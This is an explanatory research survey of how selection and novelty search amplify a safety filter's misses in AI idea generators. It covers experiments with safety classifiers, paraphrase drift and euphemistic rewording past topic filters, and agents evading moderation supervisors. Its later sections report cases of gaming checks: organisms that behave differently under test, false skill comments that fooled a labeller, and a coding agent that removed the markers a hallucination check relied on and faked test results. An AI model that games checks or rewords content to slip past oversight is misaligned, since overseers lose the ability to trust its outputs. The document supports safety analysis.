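$$P(\text{a missed idea wins}) \ge (1-\Psi_A(t))^N - (1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t))^N.$$

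The proof uses the fact that a missed idea must win if at least one missed idea scores above $t$ and no allowed idea that passes the filter does. The first term is the probability that no allowed idea passes and scores above $t$. The second is the probability that no idea, missed or allowed, passes and scores above $t$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the probability of the case in which a missed idea must win.

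The upper bound uses the opposite situation. If at least one allowed idea scores above some $s$ and no missed idea does, a missed idea can't win. Subtracting the probability of this from 1 gives

$$P(\text{a missed idea wins}) \le 1 - (1-\Psi_B(s))^N + (1-\Psi_A(s)-\Psi_B(s))^N.$$

For a batch of 10,000 ideas under the first row's assumptions, setting $t = 4$ gives $\Psi_A = 0.000031$ and $\Psi_B = 0.000023$. The two terms of the lower bound are then about 0.735 and 0.586, so a missed idea wins at least 15% of the time. Setting $s = 3.5$ gives an upper bound of 54%. The true figure is about 30%.

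The lower bound is simplest when some missed ideas score above a level that no allowed idea can exceed. At that level $\Psi_A$ is zero, and the bound becomes $1-(1-\Psi_B)^N$. Wachi and colleagues give the case $\Psi_B = 0.01$, in which a missed idea wins at least 63% of the time at $N = 100$ and 99% at $N = 500$. This is a severe case, since one in every hundred generated ideas has to be prohibited, get past the filter and outscore every possible allowed idea. In the gambling example, only one generated idea in a thousand is a missed idea. If all of those outscored every allowed idea, the bound would reach 63% at $N = 1,000$.

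Failure can also become almost certain without such a strict ceiling. This happens if a threshold $t_N$ can be chosen for each $N$ so that the expected number of allowed ideas above it, $N\Psi_A(t_N)$, approaches zero while the expected number of missed ideas above it, $N\Psi_B(t_N)$, grows without limit. In a large enough batch, practically no allowed idea reaches the threshold and many missed ideas exceed it. The probability that a missed idea wins therefore approaches 1 as $N$ grows.

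The first row of the table meets this condition, but convergence is so slow that even with ten million ideas, the bound guarantees only that a missed idea wins about three times in four. The fourth row also meets it, because of its wider spread, but the second and third don't. Wachi and colleagues prove the general version of the fourth case. If the score's overestimates have a wider normal tail for unsafe outputs than for safe ones, the unsafe outputs eventually win, as long as the true values of passing outputs differ by a limited amount.

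Selection can also return unsafe outputs almost every time even when the filter and the learned score are accurate on average. The proof uses a generator with only two possible outputs, a safe one and an unsafe one that passes the filter, with the unsafe one appearing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. The two are equally valuable, but the learned score rates the unsafe one slightly higher, so the search returns it whenever it appears in the batch of $N$ outputs, which has probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The root-mean-square errors of the filter and the score are both proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so they shrink as $\varepsilon$ does. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the filter's error is at most 0.01, yet a search of about 46,000 outputs returns the unsafe one 99% of the time.

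Accuracy still matters. The search in this example has to grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ to keep failing, so at a fixed $N$ a better filter makes failure rarer. But we can't tell from an average error rate alone whether a filter is good enough. We also need to know the size of the search and how the score treats the filter's mistakes.

### Tests in a simulation and with language models

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation. Each candidate had a 39% chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of being correctly rejected. Safe candidates had a true value of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The learned score was this value plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. Unsafe candidates therefore scored much lower on average, but the noise sometimes gave them a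 high score.

The unsafe class made up 2.3% of the returned outputs at $N = 1$ and 99.96% at $N = 8,192$. Over the same range, the average true value fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the candidates that passed kept the unsafe rate near its starting level, so the ranking caused the rise. When the team gave both classes the same noise, larger searches made the system safer, and the unsafe rate fell to zero by $N = 32$.

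The experiment with real language models produced a much smaller effect. The team took 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered the responses, and Beaver, a reward model trained to score answers, ranked them. A third model, the HarmBench classifier, judged which of the passing responses were unsafe. It served as a control classifier, meaning that it took no part in selection.

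Unsafe responses made up 9.1% of the returned outputs at $N = 1$ and 13.4% at $N = 256$. The starting figure is high because every prompt was a harmful request. To find the cause of the rise, the team separated cases where no safe response passed the filter from cases where the best unsafe response outscored the best safe one. At $N = 256$, the first accounted for only 1.6 percentage points and the second for 11.7.

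The trend reversed when the team ranked the same responses with a different reward model, Skywork, and kept the same filter decisions and safety labels. The share of unsafe outputs now fell, reaching 6.8% at $N = 256$. Cases where no safe response had passed the filter still accounted for 1.6 percentage points, but cases where an unsafe response outscored a safe one fell from 11.7 points to 5.3. Because only the reward model changed, this comparison is the best evidence that the ranking score drives amplification. It also shows that one can't predict even the direction of the effect from the filter's error rate.

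With the Beaver ranking and a different filter (ShieldGemma), the share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. The standard errors are about 1 percentage point, so this is weaker support.

The results also depend on the control classifier. The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, and a ranking that happens to favour responses it mislabels would change the measured rate without changing actual safety. The experiments also did not involve research ideas or a novelty score. They show that ranking can make a real filter's misses more common, by about half in one case, but the table's hundredfold rises remain hypothetical.

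### Molecules that cheat a score

Chemists looking for new drugs use docking programs to estimate how well each molecule in a library would bind to a target protein, then make and test the top-scoring ones. The molecules are fixed, so the source of candidates can't learn anything. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) found that as libraries grow to billions of molecules, typical top scores improve, but the chance of finding rare molecules that score well because of an error in the program also rises. In both simulations and real screens, more of these molecules reached the very top ranks in larger libraries.

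Practical Fragments (2024), a blog on drug discovery, describes later work from Brian Shoichet's group on the same problem, in which molecules that look very promising on the computer turn out to be completely inactive in the laboratory. A review, *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery*, calculates that a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce 10,000 false hits in a library of 10 billion molecules. Laboratories usually test far fewer than 10,000 molecules, so the false hits could fill the whole shortlist if they scored high enough.

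Artefacts, which score well without binding, don't always score high enough to displace the molecules that really bind. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared a screen of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger screen found more potent molecules, and hit rates rose with the docking score. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller screen, but larger searches have repeatedly produced better results in this field. In those screens, real binders evidently reached high scores often enough to stay ahead of the artefacts.

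### Which forms of Goodhart's law apply

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal. The most basic is regressional: if a measure equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest people available are unlikely to be the best players. The same effect occurs in the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, where the very highest scores come mostly from noise and the unsafe candidates have the most noise.

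The extremal form occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. In the first row of the gambling table, an idea that passes the filter has a 99.9% chance of being allowed across the whole set, but only a 57% chance if its novelty is above 4. A company that applies the first figure to its shortlist is likewise extrapolating beyond the range where the figure holds.

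Both of these forms require only selection, such as drawing more ideas and keeping the best. The causal form requires the operator to change something the measure depends on. For example, if the company instructed the generator to use rarer words, the novelty scores would rise while the products stayed the same.

The adversarial form requires another agent whose goals differ from the operator's and who responds to the measure. In the usual example, a story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A fixed generator doesn't respond to the filter and would produce the same mix of ideas without it, so a shortlist full of ideas the filter missed is not in itself evidence that the generator has learned to evade it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excluded adversarial effects from its findings because its models weren't capable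 enough to manipulate the measure, and it warned that those findings might not hold for models that were.

The harm from selection depends on the tails, as in the theorems above. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. If the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, then higher scores go with worse results among the top-scoring options.

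In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that this harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Their reasons are that a measure of human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so the error has many ways to grow, and that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers should limit optimisation on principle. The experiments above give only mixed support to the first reason, since the Skywork ranking and the cannabinoid screen both improved with more selection. The second reason applies well to topic filters. A company can see the novelty scores of all the ideas that pass, but it doesn't know which of them are missed ideas, so it can't compare the two tails without checking ideas some other way.

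### Where the theory stops

The theorems assume that every idea comes independently from the same distribution and that the filter and score stay fixed. Wachi and colleagues exclude tree search, self-refinement and planning by agents, in which earlier scores affect what the system generates next. They suspect that such systems amplify filter errors more strongly, but haven't shown this.

The far tail is also hard to estimate, because only about one passing idea in 600,000 scores above 5 under the first row's assumptions, and a normal curve fitted to a few thousand ideas gives little information about scores that high. Some novelty rewards also have a maximum, as in the Shanghai experiment. With such a reward, the share of missed ideas depends on where the threshold is, and drawing more ideas doesn't raise that share.

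An archive breaks the assumptions in two opposing ways. It lowers the scores of close copies, which limits how often any one missed product can win. But if the system also uses its kept ideas as examples, the next batch no longer comes from the same distribution. Ten examples drawn at random from all passing ideas would include a missed idea about 1% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for ten drawn from those above 3 in the first row.

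## How does the wording of prohibited ideas change under a filter?

When a generator builds on the ideas it has kept, each round starts from wordings that the filter has already passed. If one of those ideas is prohibited, later versions can be worded less and less like the filter's training examples while the idea stays the same. They can also turn into something harmless, or become so vague that nobody can tell what the idea is. The filter score may fall in all three cases, so a falling score is poor evidence that the generator is leaving the prohibited topic.

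### Four outcomes and a test for telling them apart

Paraphrase drift is a gradual change of wording over rounds of rewriting while the idea stays the same. Euphemistic reframing gives a prohibited idea a milder or more respectable name or purpose. The two often happen together, but drift can replace nearly every word without making an idea sound any better, and reframing may require only a new title.

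Two other outcomes can produce much the same classifier result. The proposal may really change topic and no longer ask anyone to do what the restriction forbids, which is what the people who wrote the restriction want. Or it may become vague, losing the details needed to tell whether it is prohibited.

A reviewer can tell the four apart by comparing what each version would have someone do. For the earlier and later versions of a product, the reviewer lists who pays, what they can receive, and what decides who receives it. The reviewer notes names and stated purposes separately, then compares the two versions. The table applies this test to the savings club with the weekly draw.

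| Later version of the club | What people would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants contribute weekly, and random selection assigns the fund to one of them | The same as before | Paraphrase drift |
| A programme to build saving habits, with weekly payments and a draw for the pot | The same, for a more respectable purpose | Euphemistic reframing |
| Members pay in every week and take the pot in turns, in an agreed order | Everyone pays, and everyone gets the pot once | Change of topic |
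| A platform that makes saving together more rewarding | The text doesn't specify | Retreat into vagueness |

The version in which members take turns shares much of the original club's wording, but it is the only one of the four that clearly isn't gambling. For the vague version, the reviewer can ask the generator for the missing steps and apply the test to the answer. If the steps have changed but customers still pay for a chance at a prize, the new idea is a different gambling product, which the restriction also covers.

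Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) needed a similar comparison in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* to measure how much language models damage the documents they edit. Their programs parse each document into parts and compare the parts. A recipe becomes a list of ingredients, quantities, steps and tips, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Generic similarity measures, including a language model acting as judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in these scores, so an embedding distance is a doubtful substitute for listing the steps. Research ideas have a less regular format than recipes, though, so listing their steps takes more judgement.

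### How drift can arise without intent

The wording of a prohibited idea can drift toward versions that pass a filter if a model keeps rewriting the idea and reusing the versions that pass, even if nothing in the system models the filter or aims to get past it. Suppose a model describes a weekly lottery in 50 different ways, and each description has a 2% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If that description goes into the next prompt as an example, many more of the new rewrites may pass because they start from a wording that already did.

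A novelty score can speed this up, because one change of wording can earn both rewards. Let $g$ be the distance from a text to the nearest known gambling product and $h$ its distance to the nearest known product of any other kind. The distance to the nearest known product overall is the smaller of the two:

$$\text{novelty} = \min(g, h).$$

A text with a novelty of 0.5 must be at least 0.5 away from every known gambling product. A filter trained on those products will tend to give such a text a low score, so selecting for novelty also selects for wording that gives the filter little evidence. A lottery described in plain banking language isn't both rewarded as novel and likely to pass the filter, because the description is close to those of ordinary savings accounts, which makes $h$ small. The effect also weakens if the novelty score compares ideas only with an archive that never admits flagged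 ideas, because distance from casino games then doesn't raise the score.

The next table follows the lottery through four rounds, using invented scores. In each round, the generator writes ten versions, and the filter flags any that score 0.5 or above. From the rest, the system picks the one that is most novel compared with existing products and starts the next round from it. An expert also rates how well each version fits the company's definition of gambling, from 0 to 1, but the system never uses these ratings.

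| Round | Version that the system keeps | Filter score | Novelty score | Expert's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A neighbourhood prize pool: members pay in weekly, and a draw gives one of them everything | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 2 | A savings club: members pay in weekly, and a random draw decides who receives the pot | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 3 | A programme for saving habits and community ties, with weekly contributions and a randomly chosen recipient | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
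| 4 | A mutual liquidity network with periodic contributions and randomised disbursement to a single member | 0.08 | 0.57 | 1.0 |

In the first round, the other nine versions mention tickets and jackpots, and the filter flags all nine. The second round gives the idea a milder name and the third adds a respectable purpose, which are both forms of euphemistic reframing. The fourth round is mostly paraphrase drift into technical language. An operator who saw only the two automatic scores would conclude that the generator was moving away from gambling and becoming more original.

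Suppose a losing version in the second round has members take the pot in turns. It scores 0.28 on the filter and 0.33 on novelty, and the expert rates it 0 because it isn't gambling. It loses to the prize draw by 0.03 on novelty, which has nothing to do with which version the company would allow. In the third round, a version in plain banking language scores 0.10 on the filter but only 0.25 on novelty, so it also loses.

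Measuring novelty against a growing archive can make the wording of a prohibited idea drift further, because close rewordings of earlier winners score low. However, this scoring rewards ideas that are really different just as readily.

### What repeated rewriting does by itself

Models that repeatedly rewrite their own text can return to similar wording instead of moving ever further from the original. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row, each time starting from the previous result. Each version soon resembled the one two steps earlier, and this pattern persisted when the team varied the prompt or alternated between four models.

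At each step, Wang and colleagues sampled ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one. A system that keeps the most novel paraphrase does nearly the opposite, so it should be less likely to settle into such a cycle. This suggests that rewriting produces varied wordings and selection determines which way the wording drifts, though the experiment didn't test this because it had no filter or novelty score.

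Rewriting also loses information. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, told three small models to rephrase 30 news articles while preserving their full meaning, and repeated this 100 times. Factual accuracy fell steadily throughout. In a separate test that translated articles into French and back, setting the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) near zero limited the loss to a slight drop in the first two rounds. Losses were larger at higher temperatures, which creative idea generators usually use.

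Better models corrupt less of a document, but still a good deal. Laban and colleagues gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into several files and then merging them. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Most models edited Python code almost without loss, so the damage depends heavily on the kind of document.

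For a prohibited idea, this loss can help the operator. Over a long chain of rewrites, the savings club may accidentally lose its prize draw and become an ordinary savings product. Drift over many rounds therefore needs something to preserve the mechanism. A score for expected revenue could do this if the draw brings in the money.

Text can also become vague because details are lost. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story about library renovations through chains of 100 calls to a Gemini model, which was instructed to share the important parts with the next agent. An average of 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, while hedged statements typically disappeared almost at once. The final texts were only about 50 words long, but their embedding similarity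 to the original was about 0.78.

Some of this loss is expected, because the instruction was to summarize. But the similarity figure matters for any check based on embeddings. A proposal can lose the one condition that decides whether it is prohibited and still be fairly similar to its earlier version, because it keeps the same subject and general aim.

### Familiar research in new words

A study of plagiarism provides the best evidence that AI-written ideas can keep a mechanism while changing its description. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts examined 50 AI-written research documents, presuming that each had an uncredited source. Thirty-six were new proposals from a generator that Chenglei Si and colleagues had published in 2024. The other 14 were examples that earlier teams had presented, including ten papers from the first version of The AI Scientist.

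The experts compared methods rather than sentences. They gave a 5 if every part of the proposed method matched a part of one or two earlier papers, a 4 if a significant portion combined two or three earlier works, and a 1 if the proposal was completely original. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers to confirm each 4 or 5. Of the 50 proposals, seven kept a 5 and five kept a 4, or 24% in total. The share was 36% when they included claims whose source authors they could not reach.

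One of the showcased proposals, on measuring a language model's uncertainty, matched a published method step by step but called the method's weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". Reviewers in the original study, who rated novelty and feasibility, did not notice the match. The generator's own check also passed the proposal. That check searches for related papers and asks a language model whether any is substantially the same, and it removed only about 1% of proposals.

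To find out where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers as proposals. The main weakness was in finding the source paper. Models given both a disguised proposal and its source recognised the match about 89% of the time, but when they had to search for the source, accuracy fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. In a smaller test, OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, found none of the 36 sources.

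A company with a written definition of gambling can check an idea's steps against it without first searching millions of papers, which is mildly encouraging for topic filters. But a classifier that has learned which words go with gambling doesn't make that comparison.

The 24% figure has some weaknesses. Experts who expect plagiarism may overestimate it, and source authors lowered the score by two points or more in four cases. All the new proposals were about language processing, and each expert chose three of five to assess. The study didn't run the same search on human-written proposals, so we don't know how much of this borrowing is specific to AI.

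The study also does not show that a model learned to evade a check. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that one might interpret the careful rewording as adversarial behaviour. But nobody had trained the model against the check, and a check that removes 1% of proposals creates very little selection pressure. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that models reword ideas from their training data because of how they generate text, whatever the researcher intends. If so, a generator can produce reworded versions of known ideas before any filter starts to select among them.

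Later work has improved both parts of the check. For a 2026 contest, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*) had language models merge two to four papers into each of 200 new articles, and six teams searched for the sources among 100,000 papers. On average, the best system placed 85% of an article's sources in its top ten results. It searched for each sentence separately, which worked better than using longer passages or the whole document. The organisers had favoured articles that still contained traceable material, so sources may be harder to find in practice.

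In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned 95 recent papers into 380 proposals at four levels of disguise. The first level changed only the voice, and the second paraphrased the text. The third gave the work a new motivation, reordered its contributions and removed the method's name. The fourth rebuilt the work from a different theoretical starting point. A model check confirmed that the core contributions were unchanged at the last two levels.

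Their check, ClaimNov, breaks a proposal into a few claims about its problem, method, resources and results. It compares each claim with similar claims in earlier papers, and a stronger model then judges the whole set of matches. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguises and only 1.5% of 400 ideas that researchers later published. Without the claim-by-claim evidence, the same judge wrongly rejected 11.8% of the published ideas. Comparing parts therefore helps with reframed ideas as well as paraphrased ones. However, each source was in a pool of at most 20 papers, so the test largely removed the search problem that made earlier checks fail.

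Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) are more optimistic about the ideas themselves. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, they asked whether multi-stage systems avoid the borrowing that Gupta and Pruthi found. Six experts rated proposals from five workflows on a scale from 0 to 5. Workflows based on Google's Co-Scientist and on Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.17 for novelty, compared with 2.17 for one in which a model repeatedly criticised and revised its own draft.

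Each of these averages comes from six ratings of how new the proposals seemed, and Saraogi and colleagues ran no plagiarism or similarity checks. That matters because reviewers rating novelty had also passed the "resonance graph" proposal. The contrast with simpler systems is also weaker than it looks, because the generator Gupta and Pruthi tested already had six stages, including a tournament. The newer workflows may well produce more original ideas, but a system that was better at rewording old ones could get the same ratings.

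### Conversations under moderation

Two simulations come closer to showing how wording changes under a filter. They involve conversations rather than research ideas, but they measure both whether a message passes the filter and whether the recipient understands it, which helps distinguish successful rewording from vagueness.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, had language models exchange information on a forbidden subject while a supervisor, consisting of a keyword filter followed by GPT-3.5, checked their messages. When the supervisor stopped a conversation, it identified the violation, and the models used that record to revise their approach before the next round. In one scenario, the models had to convey a number between 1 and 100 without discussing numbers. In two others, they arranged an illegal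 pet sale and debated the release of treated nuclear wastewater.

Participants got past the supervisor more often as the rounds went on. In the pet sale, those running on GPT-4 did so reliably after about 10 rounds, and those running on GPT-3.5 after about 25. In the wastewater forum, after ten rounds of adaptation, the GPT-4 group needed an average of about 12 attempts to get the required ten replies accepted, and the GPT-3.5 group needed about 27.

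Messages that passed the filter didn't always convey their meaning. After a pet sale, Cai and colleagues questioned both sides about four pieces of information. Often, the buyer had understood the seller's three details about the meeting, but the seller didn't know which animal the buyer wanted. The supervisor was mainly looking for talk of pets, so the prohibited information was the most likely to be lost. In the forum, GPT-3.5 mostly avoided direct references to the wastewater, and both models often failed to make their positions clear. By the test above, many of the messages that passed were closer to vagueness than to euphemistic reframing.

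A larger follow-up, *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a setup closer to an evolutionary idea generator. The participants kept a pool of written strategies, chose those that had worked before, and had a language model combine them or write new ones. The researchers ran 15 trials of 50 rounds for each of four models, with up to five turns of conversation per round. The tasks were a pet sale and a game in which each side had to convey a four-digit password.

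Conversations lasted longer without interruption and the information became more accurate over the rounds, though unevenly. The two measures rose together partly because the scoring counted any round the supervisor stopped as zero accuracy. They still diverged at times, such as around the 20th round of the password game, when DeepSeek V2 kept conversations going much longer than GPT-4o-mini but conveyed about as much information. Accuracy stayed low throughout that game and was higher in the pet sale, which offered more everyday associations to draw on.

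A varied vocabulary was not enough to get past the supervisor. In the password game, Qwen-Turbo had the highest share of distinct words of the four models but completed the fewest turns, about 51, compared with 84 for GPT-4o. Selection over many rounds did help, as participants with an evolving pool of strategies did better in the long run than those that rewrote every strategy after each failure, and the gap widened after about round 35.

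Cai and colleagues also asked 40 people to rate how well they understood the stated and implied meanings of successful GPT-4o conversations. Average scores for both were at least 3.4 out of 5, so outsiders could follow at least some of the messages, though the sample included only successes from the strongest model.

These participants had instructions to get past the supervisor and received its feedback on why they had failed. An idea generator usually has no such instruction and learns only which ideas passed. The simulations are therefore evidence that language models can adapt their wording to a filter, but not that they will do so when novelty is the only other goal. The participants also had to be understood, which limited how vague they could become. A novelty score doesn't require this, so a generator under similar pressure may become vague more easily, unless another score or a later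 experiment depends on the details.

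## What has happened in systems that searched for variety under a check?

No published experiment seems to have combined an idea generator, a reward for novelty and a filter for prohibited topics, though several studies had some of these parts. The safety test in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) covered research goals but not the ideas that a search produced from them. Liu and colleagues audited seven novelty checks from existing AI-scientist systems alongside their own, using disguised ideas prepared in advance, so no search selected for disguises that worked.

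An experiment on automated safety research comes closer, because it checked ideas during the search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents searched for training methods to make a model less sycophantic or less inclined to seek power, and used measured results to improve them. In one version, an agent could test a proposal only if a second model with web search gave it a surprise score above 60. A rejected proposal used up one iteration, and the agent could resubmit any number of times.

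The best methods from these runs had much higher novelty ratings than those from unrestricted runs. They also scored better on sycophancy and equally well on power-seeking. An agent could have raised the novelty ratings, which also came from a model, by rewording an ordinary method to sound surprising. But rewording wouldn't have improved the trained model's behaviour, so the check at least did no harm to the search. In these runs, however, novelty was the check rather than the reward, and no topic was off limits.

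The remaining evidence comes from systems that only partly resemble a filtered idea generator. In each of the four cases below, selection or training favoured whatever did well on an automatic check, and researchers later found that some of what did well should not have.

### Digital organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random changes and compete for resources such as processing time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. The researcher, Charles Ofria, wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, and this advantage interfered. He tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred,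 the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They looked harmless in the test, so the system kept them. In the main environment, where the inputs differed, they performed the tasks and copied themselves faster than their parents had.

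Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment, so that organisms could no longer recognise the test. This slowed the problem but didn't stop it, because organisms evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passes, it can still use the task to copy itself faster.

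Repeating the test would have helped only partly. An organism that performs the task half the time would get through ten tests without performing it about once in a thousand attempts, but one that performs it 5% of the time would do so in about 60% of attempts. The second organism would gain less speed from the task, but even a small advantage can build up over many generations.

Ofria finally held replication rates constant by tracking them along each lineage as the organisms evolved, instead of in a separate test. He removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

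*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent collection of such stories, credits the experiment to a 2001 study by Wilke and colleagues. Random variation, inheritance and a check with a regular error are enough to produce the result, so the organisms did not need the "understanding" of the test that the collection describes. A generator that builds on its own archive has all three.

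The pressure on the check was probably stronger here than on a topic filter, though. Selection favoured fast copying, which the check was meant to remove, while a novelty score favours prohibited ideas only in some circumstances. An organism can also behave differently inside and outside a test, whereas a filter and a person see the same text, so a prohibited idea can pass only if the filter misclassifies it. The closest equivalent of Ofria's final repair would be to judge ideas by what people would do to carry them out.

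### Programming puzzles with false labels

In *ACES* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes programming puzzles that are meant to be as varied as possible. The archive has a cell for every combination of skills, such as recursion and string manipulation. The first version has ten skills, and therefore $2^{10}$, or 1,024, cells. The program picks a combination at random, shows the model three puzzles with similar combinations, and asks for a new puzzle and solution that need the chosen skills. A Python interpreter confirms that the solution works. A language model then classifies the puzzle by the skills it requires, and the program files it in the matching cell.

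According to Dharna and colleagues, this went wrong in an ablation, an experiment that removes or reduces part of a system to see what it contributes. In this one, the archive started with only three puzzles. The generator began to list skills the puzzle supposedly required, such as tree traversal, in a detailed comment at the top of its code, even when the code was a simple script unrelated to them. The labeller copied the skills from the comment instead of working them out from the code. Most of the cells filled up, so the archive appeared to hold a wide range of sophisticated puzzles.

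Dharna and colleagues report that the team solved the problem by showing the labeller only the code. The ACES paper gives a slightly different account, in which the problem arose in preliminary experiments, the false skills were in the puzzle's description, and the team fixed it by generating that description separately. In both accounts, the labeller had relied on text in which the generator itself named the skills.

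It isn't clear how far selection caused this. The prompt named the skills to aim for, so even in the first round, before any selection, the generator might have listed them above code that didn't use them. The archive could then have made the habit more common, because stored puzzles served as examples for new ones. The archive started with only three puzzles, so most of the examples would soon have been the generator's own. False comments would have become more common over time if the archive was the main cause, but stayed about as common if it was the prompt. Neither account reports whether they became more common.

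The labeller still made ordinary mistakes after the repair. For a later version with 20 skills, Pourcel and colleagues compared the labeller's output with their own hand labels for 60 puzzles. About 71% of the skills it assigned were correct, and it assigned 75% of the skills it should have. It usually assigned two or three skills to a puzzle. If its mistakes were independent, every assigned skill would be correct for about half of the puzzles with two skills and 36% of those with three.

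Mistakes like these can make a search look more successful than it is, because a wrong label may put a puzzle in an empty cell. Suppose most of the cells for common combinations are full when 100 new puzzles arrive. The labeller labels 90 of them correctly, and 4 of these land in empty cells. It mislabels the other 10, and 6 of these land in empty cells because wrong labels tend to produce odd combinations. So 60% of the apparent discoveries are errors, even though the labeller is right 90% of the time.

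Pourcel and colleagues considered whether their generator might still be exploiting the labeller. The later version of ACES had filled up to 700 cells, far more than most of the methods they compared it with, but that count depended on the labels. They therefore measured the distances between puzzles in two embeddings that ACES had not used. ACES also beat the other methods on these measures, which suggests that much of the variety was real. A competing method that had searched for variety in one of the two embeddings did fairly well in that one, but less well in the other embedding and on the skill labels. A novelty score based on a single embedding could mislead in the same way.

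ACES resembles a filtered idea generator more closely than the digital organisms do. One language model writes the candidates, another classifies them, and an archive feeds the results back into later prompts. The main difference is that ACES prohibited no subject, so the false comments made dull puzzles look new rather than making forbidden ones look acceptable. But a topic filter that relied on a proposal's stated purpose would have the same weakness, and a generator could get past it by describing a prohibited subject in euphemisms.

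Unlike the labeller, the interpreter ran the code, so a comment could not change its result, and neither account mentions any puzzles that got past it. A topic filter has no equivalent of the interpreter, because a program can't run a research idea to find out whether it is prohibited.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a diversity search for prompts to test the safety of language models, which ended up fooling its own evaluator.

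### A coding agent that removed the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that improves itself by rewriting its own program. It archives earlier versions, and any of them can become the parent of a new version, so the search can return to an approach that looked poor at first.

Its developers used it to try to correct a fault in the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

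To detect made-up tool calls, the program added special markers to its records whenever the agent really used a tool. The model's input included these records, so when it imitated a tool call, it tended to imitate the markers too. Markers in the model's own text therefore showed that it had made up a call. Each version of the agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding made-up calls and, once it had avoided them, up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

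One version scored 1.67 without gaming the check. The versions leading up to it first improved the records, then tried remedies such as deleting made-up tool calls from the output. Another version reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications. It did so by no longer writing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them, and without solving the problem. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the check found none in its text, whether or not it was still making up calls.

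The new code recorded each tool's name, input and result in a structured format, and a comment described this as a replacement for the text markers. A reviewer could easily have taken the change for routine tidying, since the records still contained the same information, though no longer in the form that the check searched for.

The developers had hidden the check's code from the agent while it modified itself. They report that gaming was more frequent when they left the code visible, but give no figures. Hiding the code evidently helped, but it didn't prevent gaming entirely. The instruction not to change the markers may have made hiding the code less effective, because it showed the agent that the markers mattered. But a search that tries many edits can also find one that disables a check without any information about how the check works. The developers don't describe a further repair.

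An idea generator normally can't edit the records its topic filter uses, but it writes all of the text the filter reads. Paraphrases that drift away from casino vocabulary can therefore have much the same effect as removing the markers. The comparison is limited because the marker check was a fixed rule rather than a trained classifier, and the evidence comes from one version of the agent in one run.

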